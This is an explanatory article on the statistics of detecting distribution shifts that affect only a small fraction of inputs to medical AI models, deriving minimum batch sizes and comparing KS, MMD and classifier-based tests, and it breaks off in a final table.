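# Detecting distribution shifts confined to rare groups of inputs: sample size and statistical power

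## What shift tests compare and what counts as a rare shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to validate a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. When a hospital replaces a scanner, or a screening programme opens in a new district, the error rates from the validation study may no longer hold. Shift detection means checking for such differences while the model is running, often using only the inputs. An operator keeps a set of inputs from the validation period, called the reference sample, then collects a batch of recent inputs and tests whether the two could have come from the same distribution.

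In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stresses statistically valid monitoring of medical software after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan. The paper proposes running monitoring as a set of formal hypothesis tests, each with a known error rate.

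### Why operators often have no labels

The obvious way to check a model is to compare its answers with the correct ones, called labels. In medicine, labels tend to arrive late. A diagnosis may follow the image by days, weeks or months (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*). Paying experts to label images sooner can cost too much. In breast screening, a biopsy confirms the diagnosis, but it has not been done yet when the model analyses the mammogram (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*).

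A woman whose mammogram looks clear usually has no biopsy. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, researchers followed participants for two years to find cancers that surfaced after a clear screen. These made up 82 of the 420 cancers in the AI-supported arm, according to NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*. Even then the label can be ambiguous. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that some of these tumours develop quickly between screenings, so a late diagnosis does not prove that anyone misread the original image.

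Some inputs are never labeled. For example, if an AI system reports "normal" chest X-rays on its own, hospitals lose the audits in which one radiologist's report is used to check another's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists still read a random selection of those X-rays, which restores some labels but takes radiologists' time.

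*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how waiting for labels can delay detection. In the simulation, a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. With instant labels, a label-based alarm went off soon after the decline began. A one-week label delay made the alarm go off several simulation steps later, with each step lasting about 1.7 days. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

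### How a two-sample test works

Only the inputs are left to compare. Much of the later work follows the procedure in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). It starts from the null hypothesis that the reference sample and the batch come from the same distribution, then uses a two-sample test to check whether the data are compatible with that hypothesis.

Images have too many pixels for a direct comparison to work well, so the operator first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, such as the probabilities that the monitored model assigns to each diagnosis or features that another neural network extracts. The operator then computes a test statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two samples are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a simple example. For a given measurement, the operator calculates the share of inputs at or below each possible value,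 both in the reference sample and in the batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. It ranges from 0, when the samples match exactly on that measurement, to 1, when they do not overlap.

Two samples from the same distribution still differ slightly by chance, so the operator needs to know how large a difference chance can produce. The operator can estimate this by shuffling the samples together. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) computed the statistic on 200 reference X-rays and 200 from the monitored set, then pooled all 400 and split them at random into two new groups of 200. They did the random split 999 times, computing the statistic each time. If there is no shift, the original split is like any other random split, and its statistic should look like the others. The p-value is (1 + b)/1,000, where b is the number of random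 splits with a statistic at least as large as the original. If b were 12, the p-value would be 0.013.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed when nothing has changed. People often misread it as the probability that nothing has changed. The operator picks a threshold α, by convention 5%, and the test reports a shift whenever the p-value is at or below α. This threshold sets the false-alarm rate. At 5%, the test will report a shift in about one unchanged batch in twenty, or about 18 times a year if it runs daily.

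A threshold set without this kind of calibration does not control the rate of false alarms. One of the monitors in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* raised an alert whenever a measure of distance between distributions exceeded 0.1 on any of 22 input features. Chance variation sometimes pushed the distance above 0.1, so the monitor raised alerts before any drift had begun.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real shift, and the usual target is 80%. Researchers measure it by creating a known shift, drawing many pairs of samples, running the test on each pair and counting the detections. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) did this with retinal photographs in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. In one experiment, the reference sample contained images of every acceptable quality, while the deployment sample contained only images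 from the lowest acceptable grade. Their best test, which trains a classifier to tell reference images from deployment images, detected this same shift 14% of the time with 10 images in each test sample, 47% with 50, 81% with 100 and 96% with 200.

A test that reports no shift may therefore just lack the power to detect one. Koch and colleagues compared a reference sample of retinal photographs from men and women with a batch from women only. At a sample size of 500, the same method, trained on 1,000 images, reported a shift in 4% of trials, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. When trained on 30,000 images, it reported a shift in 79%. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but the method could detect the difference with enough training images.

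### Changes that no test on inputs can detect

More input data does not help detect a concept change, in which the inputs look the same but their correct answers have changed. *CheXstray* (2022), a paper on drift monitoring for chest X-rays, gives the example of a model that predicts from the X-ray whether a COVID patient will die. As treatments improve, patients whose lungs look just as bad as before survive more often, so the predictions become wrong even though the images have not changed. *CheXstray* assumes that no such change occurs and tests only for changes in the inputs. This is a common choice, and there is almost no alternative without labels.

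The joint distribution of an input x and its correct answer y splits into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), how likely each answer is given the input. A concept change alters p(y|x) and leaves p(x) alone. An unlabelled test computes its statistic from x only, even when it tests the model's predictions, since a fixed model calculates those from x. If p(x) has not changed, the statistic has the same distribution as before, and the test raises an alarm at its false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's power against a concept change therefore stays at 5% however many inputs it uses.

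*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which pure concept change left every label-free metric exactly unchanged. The experiment is a sound check of the software, but its result already followed from the algebra.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled reference distribution and the new input distribution, as if from an infinite batch, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new inputs cannot be determined without a further assumption that pins down the new p(y|x). In their example, the inputs form two overlapping bell curves, one for each diagnosis, and the proportions of the two curves change. One possible explanation is that one diagnosis has become more common while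 each diagnosis still looks as it did. Another is that only the mix of inputs has changed, and an input of a given appearance carries the same odds of disease as before. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases but the model's error rate differs, so a test that easily detects the shift still cannot determine its effect on accuracy.

In practice, a concept change may come with some change in the inputs, and that part is detectable. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes this exception for what it calls mixture drift. For a pure concept change, the test has to compare inputs together with their labels, as Dolin and colleagues' test does. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), the wider literature usually calls a change in the answers "real drift" and a change in the inputs "virtual drift" or "data drift".

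### Rare shifts as mixtures

A shift is rare when it affects only a small fraction of inputs. Let G be the distribution of inputs from one small group and R the distribution of all other inputs. If the group makes up a fraction ε of inputs, a random input comes from G with probability ε and from R otherwise, so the inputs follow the mixture (1 − ε)R + εG. Let G′ be the group's new distribution, ε₀ its old share of inputs, and N the distribution of a kind of input absent from the reference sample. The inputs can then change in three ways.

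| Change | Reference | Deployment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group change | (1 − ε)R + εG | (1 − ε)R + εG′ | ε(G′ − G) |
| Prevalence change | (1 − ε₀)R + ε₀G | (1 − ε)R + εG | (ε − ε₀)(G − R) |
| New kind of input | R | (1 − ε)R + εN | ε(N − R) |

The small factor in the last column is what makes rare shifts hard to detect. Suppose ε is 1% and the group's images change beyond recognition. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap for some measurement might be as large as 1 within the group, but the true gap over all inputs cannot exceed 0.01, because the other 99% have not changed.

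Experimenters build their artificial shifts in much the same way. For a 10% shift towards men in a batch of 500, Kore and colleagues drew 450 patients as before and added 50 men. The share of men rises by less than ten points because the 450 already include men. If half of them were men, the share would rise from 50% to 55%. Kore and colleagues tested shifts from 5% to 50% of the batch, and Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or all of their inputs, so neither team tested a shift as small as 1%.

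A software update can cause a within-group change. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated an update that made a mammography scanner's images sharper. The women and their cancers stayed the same, but the cancer-detection model's balance between sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) changed suddenly. The simulated site had only one scanner, so the update affected every image. In a large screening network where that scanner produces one mammogram in a hundred, the same update would be a rare shift, and the group would be that scanner's images.

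The retinal data also provide an example of a prevalence change. Native American patients supplied 261 of the 26,150 test images that Koch and colleagues used, or 1%. The model's sensitivity for diabetic eye disease that needs referral was 0.50 in this group, against 0.66 overall. The 0.50 is a rough estimate, since only the diseased eyes among those 261 images count towards it. If a hospital adopted the model in a district where the group makes up 3% of patients, the proportions would change, but each new image would resemble images already in the validation set. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) points out that no single member of such a subgroup is atypical, so methods that examine inputs one by one for outliers will miss the change. Some papers, including *Automatic dataset shift identification to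 support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), use the similar term "prevalence shift" more narrowly, for a change in how common a disease is. A prevalence change in the wider sense used here can concern any group, sick or healthy.

COVID-19 brought a new kind of input to chest radiography. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, where a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs rapidly became more frequent from March 2020. Real events seldom fit neatly into the table's categories. Patients with other complaints stayed away during the same weeks, so the prevalence of existing diseases in the X-rays also changed. The retinal study has a clearer example in photographs too poor for anyone to grade, which the reference sample excluded altogether. In batches made up entirely of these photographs,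 two of the three tests detected the shift every time with only about 50 images.

### A group of one in a hundred

If a screening model receives 2,000 inputs a day and 1% of them come from one patient group, that group supplies about 20 inputs a day. A batch of 10,000 takes five days to collect and contains about 100 inputs from the group, though by chance alone the number will usually be between 80 and 120.

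Suppose that the group's images change and the model starts to fail on them. The batch contains 100 changed images, twice as many as those tests needed for the ungradable photographs, but they are mixed with some 9,900 unchanged ones. The operator could collect a larger batch, but on each extra day the failing model would process another 20 or so images from the group. That rate also assumes a busy service with 2,000 inputs a day. Kore and colleagues note that a small provider may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. What batch size and what test would reveal a change in those 100 images?

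## How large a batch must be at the least

A batch of 10,000 inputs that includes 100 changed images can be far larger than an operator needs to detect the shift, or far too small, depending on how much the changed images differ from the rest of the batch and whether the operator can identify the group they come from. However, one lower limit on batch size depends only on the fraction of inputs affected.

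### A floor for every test

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 30% of old inputs and 42% of new ones are darker than some level, the distance is at least 0.12. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. When a fraction ε of inputs changes, the distance between the old and new distributions of a single input is at most ε, as is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap. For a prevalence change, the distance is at most the change in the group's share.

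An alarm is an event, so the power can exceed α by at most the total variation distance between old and new batches. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, state this in terms of errors, with the smallest possible sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss equal to one minus that distance. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, cite a textbook by Lucien Le Cam and Grace Lo Yang for an equivalent formula.

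That leaves the distance between whole batches. Imagine generating an old batch and a new batch side by side, so that the two inputs at each position are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. All n positions then match with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the two batches match, the test gives the same result on both, so the two alarm probabilities can differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, quotes the inequality for two inputs, and applying it repeatedly gives the formula for n. The result is

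power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

For 80% power at a false-alarm rate of 5%, (1 − ε)^n must be at most 0.25. This requires at least 14 inputs when ε is 10%, 138 when it is 1% and 1,386 when it is 0.1%. A larger reference sample cannot lower these minimums, because it comes from the same distribution whether or not the new inputs have changed and so adds nothing to the distance. The minimums apply even if the operator knows the old distribution perfectly.

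There is a minimum batch size because a batch with no inputs from the affected group looks the same with or without the change. At ε = 1%, a quarter of all batches of 138 inputs contain none from that group.

Some real tests come close to this floor. Suppose a faulty scanner starts to send blank frames, which never occur in the reference distribution, and the operator raises an alarm at the first one. If a fraction ε of inputs are blank, the chance of seeing at least one in n inputs is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which reaches 80% at 16 inputs for ε = 10%, 161 for 1% and 1,609 for 0.1%. These sample sizes are slightly above the floor because the floor allows a 5% false-alarm rate, and this rule never raises a false alarm.

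*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) treats the same situation as a choice between two coins, one that never lands heads and one that lands heads with probability ε. A stricter limit on false alarms requires no extra flips, since the first coin cannot cause one, but a stricter limit on misses multiplies the number of flips by a logarithmic factor. When blank frames make up 1% of inputs, raising the power from 80% to 99% increases the required batch from 161 inputs to 459.

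### The cost of comparing averages

Most changes are less obvious than a blank frame. Suppose the software update that sharpens one scanner's mammograms raises that scanner's average sharpness by d standard deviations, where the standard deviation is taken over all images. The operator compares the average sharpness of the batch with that of the reference sample. If the scanner supplies a fraction ε of the images, the overall average rises by only εd standard deviations.

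With n images in each sample, chance makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n), in the same units. A two-sided test at 5% raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.960 times this amount. For the difference to clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 times the amount above it. So εd must equal 2.802 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

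n = 15.7/(ε²d²) in each sample.

This is the usual formula for planning a clinical trial that compares two means, with εd as the difference between them. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula and illustrates it with an invented trial of watermelon extract for high blood pressure. To detect a fall of 7 mmHg when the standard deviation among patients is 10 mmHg, each arm needs 33 patients. If the extract produced that fall in only one patient in a hundred, the average fall would be 0.07 mmHg and each arm would need about 320,000 patients.

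For a change of one standard deviation within the group, the formula gives about 1,570 inputs per sample at ε = 10%, 157,000 at 1% and 15.7 million at 0.1%. A service that receives 2,000 inputs a day would take less than a day, eleven weeks and more than 21 years, respectively, to collect these batches. In that time the model would process 157, 1,570 and 15,700 changed inputs, so a failing model handles more members of a rarer group before this test is likely to detect the change.

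With a batch of 10,000 and an equally large reference sample, the test has 11% power to detect the change at ε = 1%, not far above its false-alarm rate. For 80% power at that size, the scanner's images would have to shift by about four standard deviations, or the change would have to affect 4% of inputs instead of 1%. That 4% is the test's minimum detectable fraction for a one-standard-deviation change.

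Unlike the floor, this calculation depends on the reference sample. With m reference inputs and n inputs in the batch, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/m + 1/n. Even if one sample is unlimited, the other needs 7.85/(ε²d²) inputs, or 78,500 in the 1% case. The retinal test set of 26,150 images is large by medical standards, but using it as the reference sample would limit the power of this comparison to 37%, no matter how many new images the hospital collected.

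A stricter significance threshold also requires a larger batch here. An operator who tests daily and wants fewer false alarms might lower α to 1%, which raises the critical value from 1.960 to 2.576 and the minimum batch size from 157,000 to about 234,000.

### Why the rate is 1/ε in some cases and 1/ε² in others

At ε = 1%, the gap between 138 and 157,000 is too large to be explained by a poor choice of test. Part of it comes from the kind of change, and Kontorovich isolates this part with two examples. In the first, a feature that no input had before appears in a fraction 1/n of inputs. In the second, a feature that about half of inputs have becomes more common by 1/n, in absolute terms. With n = 100, the feature goes from 0% to 1% in the first example and from 49.5% to 50.5% in the second. The total variation distance for a single input is 0.01 in both, but for a batch of 100 it is 0.63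 in the first and at most 0.10 in the second.

One extra percentage point stands out where there was nothing before, but it is easy to lose among the chance fluctuations of a common feature. The chi-square divergence puts a number on this. For an old distribution Q and a new distribution P, it is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P − Q)²/Q,

summed over all possible inputs, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous measurements. It squares the change at each point and divides by how common such inputs already were. For an operator who knows both distributions, the batch needed is roughly a constant divided by χ², as long as χ² is small.

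Take a new kind of input with distribution N that falls among the inputs the model already receives, which have distribution R. The change at each point is ε(N − R) and the old density is R, so the divergence is

χ² = Σ ε²(N − R)²/R = ε² χ²(N‖R).

A group one-tenth as common then requires a batch a hundred times as large. Detecting a change within the group requires just as large a batch if other inputs are common in the same range of measurements.

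Now suppose instead that the group has a region to itself, where no other inputs fall. The group changes from G to G′ within the region. The change at each point is ε(G′ − G), but the old density there is only εG, because the group's own members are all there is. One factor of ε cancels:

χ² = Σ ε²(G′ − G)²/(εG) = ε χ²(G′‖G).

A tenfold smaller fraction now requires only a tenfold larger batch.

A region can be defined by anything the operator records. The sharper mammograms may look much like those from other scanners, but if the operator records the scanner for each image, they can be separated from the other 99% and their average sharpness compared on its own. If d is the change in units of the group's own standard deviation, this comparison needs about 15.7/d² of the scanner's images in each sample, and so 15.7/(εd²) images overall. For d = 1, that is 157, 1,570 and 15,700 images at fractions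 of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. In the batch of 10,000, the scanner's 100 images are enough to detect a change of 0.4 standard deviations, a tenth of the smallest change that comparing overall averages could detect.

The quadratic growth in the required batch size has two possible causes. The changed inputs may overlap with the rest, so that nothing in the recorded data separates them. Or they may be separable, but the operator doesn't know where to look and so averages over all inputs. In the second case, a test that targets the changed inputs more closely can avoid much of the increase.

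In the first case, no test can. *Statistical and Computational Limits for Sparse Matrix Detection* (2018) describes the chi-square divergence as the variance of the likelihood ratio, the number that says how many times more probable the data are under P than under Q. Write the alarm as a variable that equals 1 when the test raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. The amount by which the power exceeds α is then the covariance between the alarm and the likelihood ratio in unchanged batches. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218, so a gain of 0.75 requires the likelihood ratio to have a standard deviation of at least 3.44. The divergence between whole batches must therefore be at least 11.8. For independent inputs, 1 + χ² multiplies from one input to the next, which gives

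n ≥ 2.55/ln(1 + χ²), or about 2.55/χ² when χ² is small.

χ² depends on how far the new inputs lie from the old ones. Suppose that the old measurements follow a bell curve and the new kind of input follows another bell curve of the same width, d standard deviations away. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) then gives χ²(N‖R) = e^(d²) − 1, which is 1.72 when d = 1. At that distance, every test based on this measurement needs a batch of at least about 150 inputs at ε = 10%, 14,900 at 1% and 1.49 million at 0.1%. The comparison of averages needs about ten times as many in each sample. A better test could need fewer, but at 0.1% it would still need at least about 1.49 million, far more than 1,386.

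The chi-square bound falls quickly as the distance d grows, because of the exponential in the formula. At d = 3 the divergence between the two curves is about 8,100, so the chi-square bound at ε = 1% is only 5 inputs, and the floor of 138 is the stricter limit. At this distance, the chi-square bound overtakes the floor only once ε drops to somewhere between 0.1% and 0.01%. So for groups of the size that operators usually worry about, a new kind of input three standard deviations away can behave almost like one that does not overlap with the usual inputs. Cai and Wu derive the exact detection boundary when ε shrinks as the batch grows, which matters mainly for tests designed for small fractions.

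Jamieson and colleagues combine both limits in one theorem about a monitor that keeps sampling until it signals that a rare component is present. If the monitor's false-alarm probability is at most δ, the expected number of inputs it needs to detect a real component is at least the larger of (1 − δ)/ε and ln(1/δ)/(ε²χ²).

The batch must be larger when the old average is unknown. The null hypothesis is then that all inputs follow one bell curve, wherever its centre may be. This applies to an operator who wants to ignore a slight change in brightness across all images and detect only a change in a small group. A single bell curve with a slightly different centre can match the group's effect on the average, so the test has to rely on the shape of the distribution. For changes d of up to one standard deviation, the lower bound on batch size grows as 1/(ε²d⁴), whereas a batch of order 1/(ε²d²)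 is enough when everything is known. Halving d therefore multiplies the bound by sixteen instead of four.

### How far apart the two rates can be

The Hellinger distance covers the overlapping and the recognisable case with one formula. Its square is

H² = Σ (√P − √Q)².

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) states two standard facts about the squared Hellinger distance H² between two known distributions. Telling the distributions apart with error probabilities that add up to at most 10% takes a batch of 1/H² inputs, up to a constant factor. H² always lies between TV² and 2TV, where TV is the total variation distance for a single input. Detecting a shift with TV = ε therefore takes between 1/ε and 1/ε² inputs, again up to constants.

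The upper limit comes from a simple test that counts the inputs in the region where one distribution exceeds the other, which assumes that the operator knows the region. The limit is also stated in terms of TV rather than ε, and the two can differ. A bell curve that moves by one standard deviation is at a TV distance of 0.38 from its old position, so if the move affects 1% of inputs, TV can be no more than 0.0038. This difference, the constants, and the need to estimate the old average from a sample explain why 157,000 is more than a hundred times 138.

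Avital and colleagues explain H² by giving each possible input a score, (P − Q)/(P + Q), which is 1 or −1 if the input can occur under only one of the two distributions and close to 0 if it is about equally likely under both. H² is within constant factors of the average squared score. When a rare component overlaps with the bulk, nearly every input has a score of order ε, so the average square is of order ε². When the change is unmistakable, only a fraction ε of inputs has a nonzero score, but those scores are 1 or −1, so the average square is of order ε and H² is larger than when nearly every input has a small score.

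Small errors in the data can also hide the inputs that best distinguish the two distributions. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct an example with three possible inputs. In one version, the first two each occur half the time under the old distribution and the third never occurs. Under the new distribution, the three occur 49%, 50.8% and 0.2% of the time. The third input accounts for only a fifth of the total variation distance but 96% of H². If errors corrupt up to 0.1% of each sample, then in the worst case the third input appears in 0.1% of both samples and no longer distinguishes them. H² falls by a factor of about 32, and the required batch grows accordingly. They show that, in general, this kind of contamination can raise the required batch size from 1/ε to 1/ε².

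This contamination is a deliberate worst case, and ordinary data errors will seldom resemble a new kind of input so closely. Still, an operator who counts on a 1/ε rate should check the reference sample for stray examples of what the monitor is meant to catch. If a few blank frames are already among the validation images, for example, an alarm at the first blank frame is no longer justified, and the operator has to compare two small frequencies instead.

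### When a group doubles its share

To detect a change in the prevalence of a recognisable group, the operator counts the group's members in each sample and tests whether the proportions differ. Suppose the reference sample contains about λ members and the batch about 2λ, so the expected difference is λ. Counts of rare events have a variance about equal to their mean, so the difference has a variance of about 3λ. For 80% power, λ must be about 2.8 times √(3λ), so λ is about 23.5.

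The operator needs enough data for the reference sample to contain about 23 members of the group and the batch about twice as many. The full formula for two proportions in Hickey and colleagues gives nearly the same answer. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 inputs in each sample, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. The batch of 10,000 is easily large enough for the first but less than half the size needed for the second.

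The required sample size grows as 1/ε because the rise is proportional to the group's old share. Smaller proportional changes require much larger samples. If the group's share rose from 1% to 1.1%, the operator would need about 163,000 inputs in each sample. In the retinal example, where the share of Native American patients rises from 1% to 3%, about 770 patients in each sample would be enough.

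That last figure depends on the hospital recording each patient's ethnicity. If it had only the photographs, the group could not be fully separated from other patients, and the required batch size would go back towards 1/ε².

### The batch sizes together

All figures in the table are for 80% power at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Figures marked "batch" apply when the old distribution is known exactly. For figures marked "each", the reference sample and the batch must both be that large. For the group whose share doubles, ε is its share before the change.

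| Change and test | Sample | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | Grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, lower limit for every test | batch | 14 | 138 | 1,386 | 1/ε |
| Unmistakable new inputs, alarm at the first one | batch | 16 | 161 | 1,609 | 1/ε |
| Known group moves by one standard deviation, averages within the group | each | 157 | 1,570 | 15,700 | 1/ε |
| Known group doubles its share, proportions | each | 200 | 2,300 | 23,500 | 1/ε |
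| New inputs overlap the old, one standard deviation away, lower limit for every test | batch | 150 | 14,900 | 1.49 million | 1/ε² |
| Group moves by one standard deviation, overall averages | each | 1,570 | 157,000 | 15.7 million | 1/ε² |

The two lower limits follow exactly from their assumptions, apart from rounding. The rows that compare averages or proportions use the normal approximation, which works well for large samples but slightly underestimates the size needed when samples are small. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation below about 30 per group. This affects the comparison within a known group, which uses only 16 members per sample. The exact calculation gives 17, and the number of members in a batch also varies by chance, so an operator should allow for somewhat more.

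The formula for averages also assumes that the measurement varies equally in both samples, but a group that moves away from the others makes the batch slightly more variable. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a formula for unequal variances. If the group started at the overall average, this formula raises the minimum batch size from 1,570 to about 1,640 at ε = 10%, and by about half a percent at ε = 1%.

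Dependence between inputs can cause a larger error than either approximation. Every figure in the table is calculated for independent inputs, but a screening visit produces several images of the same woman, and images from one day share the same staff and machine settings. Four nearly identical images carry little more information than one. An operator should therefore count women rather than images, and should expect to need more women than the table gives if images from the same day or site are also correlated.

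## How common two-sample tests perform when few inputs change

Comparing average sharpness works only if the operator chose sharpness in advance. Operators rarely know what will change, so most monitoring relies on general-purpose, global tests: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a kernel method called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), or a classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones. In their standard forms, the batch size they need grows as 1/ε², sometimes even when a simpler rule would need a batch that grows only as 1/ε.

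### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

When a fraction ε of inputs changes, the true Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) gap is at most ε, whatever the measurement. Two unchanged samples of n inputs each also show a gap, which exceeds √(ln(2/α)/n) with a probability of about α. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this threshold is 1.92/√n. The largest possible true gap reaches it when

n = ln(2/α)/ε² = 3.7/ε² in each sample,

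or about 37,000 inputs at ε = 1%. If the reference sample is unlimited, the batch can be half as large.

Chance can push the observed gap over the threshold at a slightly smaller sample size. If the operator of the faulty scanner that sends blank frames runs a KS test on brightness, the test reaches 80% power at ε = 1% with about 33,000 images in each sample. An alarm that goes off at the first blank frame reaches the same power with a batch of only 161. The KS test needs so many more images because it applies the same threshold across the whole distribution. Chance produces sizeable gaps in the middle of a distribution but hardly any at the extremes, where there are few inputs. A 1% gap at the dark end would therefore be very unlikely in unchanged data, but the test gives it no more weight than a 1% gap in the middle.

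Smaller changes require larger samples to detect. If a group starts at the overall average and moves by one standard deviation, the true gap is 0.38ε, and at ε = 1% it reaches the threshold with about 252,000 inputs in each sample. The comparison of overall averages had 80% power with 157,000. However, the KS test can also detect changes that don't affect the average, such as a wider spread.

Most operators monitor many measurements at once. Running K separate tests at 5% each would raise more false alarms, so the usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each test at α/K. The formula becomes n = ln(2K/α)/ε². At ε = 1%, this gives about 60,000 inputs for ten measurements and 117,000 for 3,072, the number of colour values in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The number of measurements therefore affects the sample size much less than ε does, since about three hundred times as many measurements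 only double the sample.

Testing each measurement separately can also miss some shifts however large the sample is. If a scanner update changes how brightness and sharpness vary together but leaves the distribution of each unchanged, no test on a single measurement can detect it. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) compared tests on five families of artificial data streams in which the rule linking the features to a class label changed. They included the label in the tested data. Separate KS tests missed the change in every stream of two families, while MMD detected it in all five.

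### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares whole inputs instead of one measurement at a time. It starts from a kernel κ(x, x′), a similarity score that equals 1 for two identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Rabanser and colleagues used exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ) and set σ to the median distance between the points in both samples. The squared MMD is then

average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

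If nothing has changed, a reference input is about as similar to a batch input as to another reference input, so the result is close to 0. Shuffling the pooled samples, as before, shows how far from 0 the result can be by chance.

To see how ε enters, think of each distribution as having a profile that gives, for every possible input, its average similarity to members of that distribution. MMD is a distance between two such profiles. Because the profiles are averages, the profile of a mixture is the mixture of the profiles. In a within-group change, the unchanged inputs therefore cancel out, leaving ε times the difference between the group's new and old profiles. Squaring gives

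MMD²(old, new) = ε² MMD²(G, G′).

The squared MMD between the distributions before and after the shift is exactly ε² MMD²(R, N) when a new kind of input appears, and exactly (ε − ε₀)² MMD²(G, R) when the prevalence of an existing group changes.

Suppose the squared MMD between the group's old and new images is 0.5. Over all inputs, it is 0.005 when the group makes up 10% of them and 0.00005 when it makes up 1%. With n inputs in each sample, chance variation in the estimate is of order 1/n, with a constant that depends on the kernel and the data. At n = 1,000, 1/n is 0.001. The squared MMD is five times that value for the 10% group and one-twentieth of it for the 1% group. Each sample needs about 20,000 inputs for 1/n to fall to 0.00005.

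*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) analyses a test that combines several kernels and applies it to the same kind of mixture. If the contaminated fraction ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, the test's power approaches a fixed value. The required sample size therefore still grows as 1/ε², and a better set of kernels reduces only the constant factor.

*Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) reports experiments on detecting a small admixture of unusual cells in flow cytometry, which measures cells one by one. The smallest admixture that MMD could detect also fell as 1/√n. For a test based on an estimated density ratio, it fell almost as fast as 1/n when the signal was moderate or strong, but MMD did better with a weak signal and small samples. The density-ratio test also had an extra sample from which to learn what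 the contamination looks like, and few operators have such a sample.

Exact MMD is also hard to compute for large samples because it needs a similarity score for every pair of inputs, and two samples of 157,000 inputs each contain about 49 billion pairs. Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on at most 1,000 inputs for this reason. An approximation called random Fourier features replaces the kernel with a few hundred numbers per input. The operator averages these numbers in each sample and measures the distance between the averages, so the computation grows only in proportion to n. This makes large batches feasible, but the factor ε² remains.

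### Classifiers that tell old inputs from new ones

The operator can also train a classifier to guess whether an input comes from the reference sample or the batch. This needs no diagnoses, since the operator knows which sample each input came from. The operator trains the classifier on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time on the held-out inputs, so significantly better accuracy indicates a shift.

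A classifier's accuracy at telling the two samples apart is at most 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between their single-input distributions. TV is at most ε, the fraction of inputs that changed, so accuracy cannot exceed 1/2 + ε/2, or 50.5% when 1% of inputs have changed. The other 99% of the batch look like the reference sample, so the classifier can only guess which sample they came from.

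With N held-out inputs, half from each sample, chance accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. A one-sided test at 5% has 80% power when ε/2 is 2.487 times this amount, which gives

N = 6.2/ε².

At ε = 1%, the test requires about 62,000 held-out inputs, 31,000 from each sample. Training uses another 31,000 from each, so each sample must contain about 62,000 inputs in total.

The table gives the number of inputs needed in each sample to detect an unmistakable change. The KS rows give the sample size at which the true gap reaches the test's threshold. The classifier row gives the sample size for 80% power, assuming a perfect classifier. MMD has no row because its constant depends on the kernel.

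| Test | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, one measurement | 370 | 36,900 | 3.7 million |
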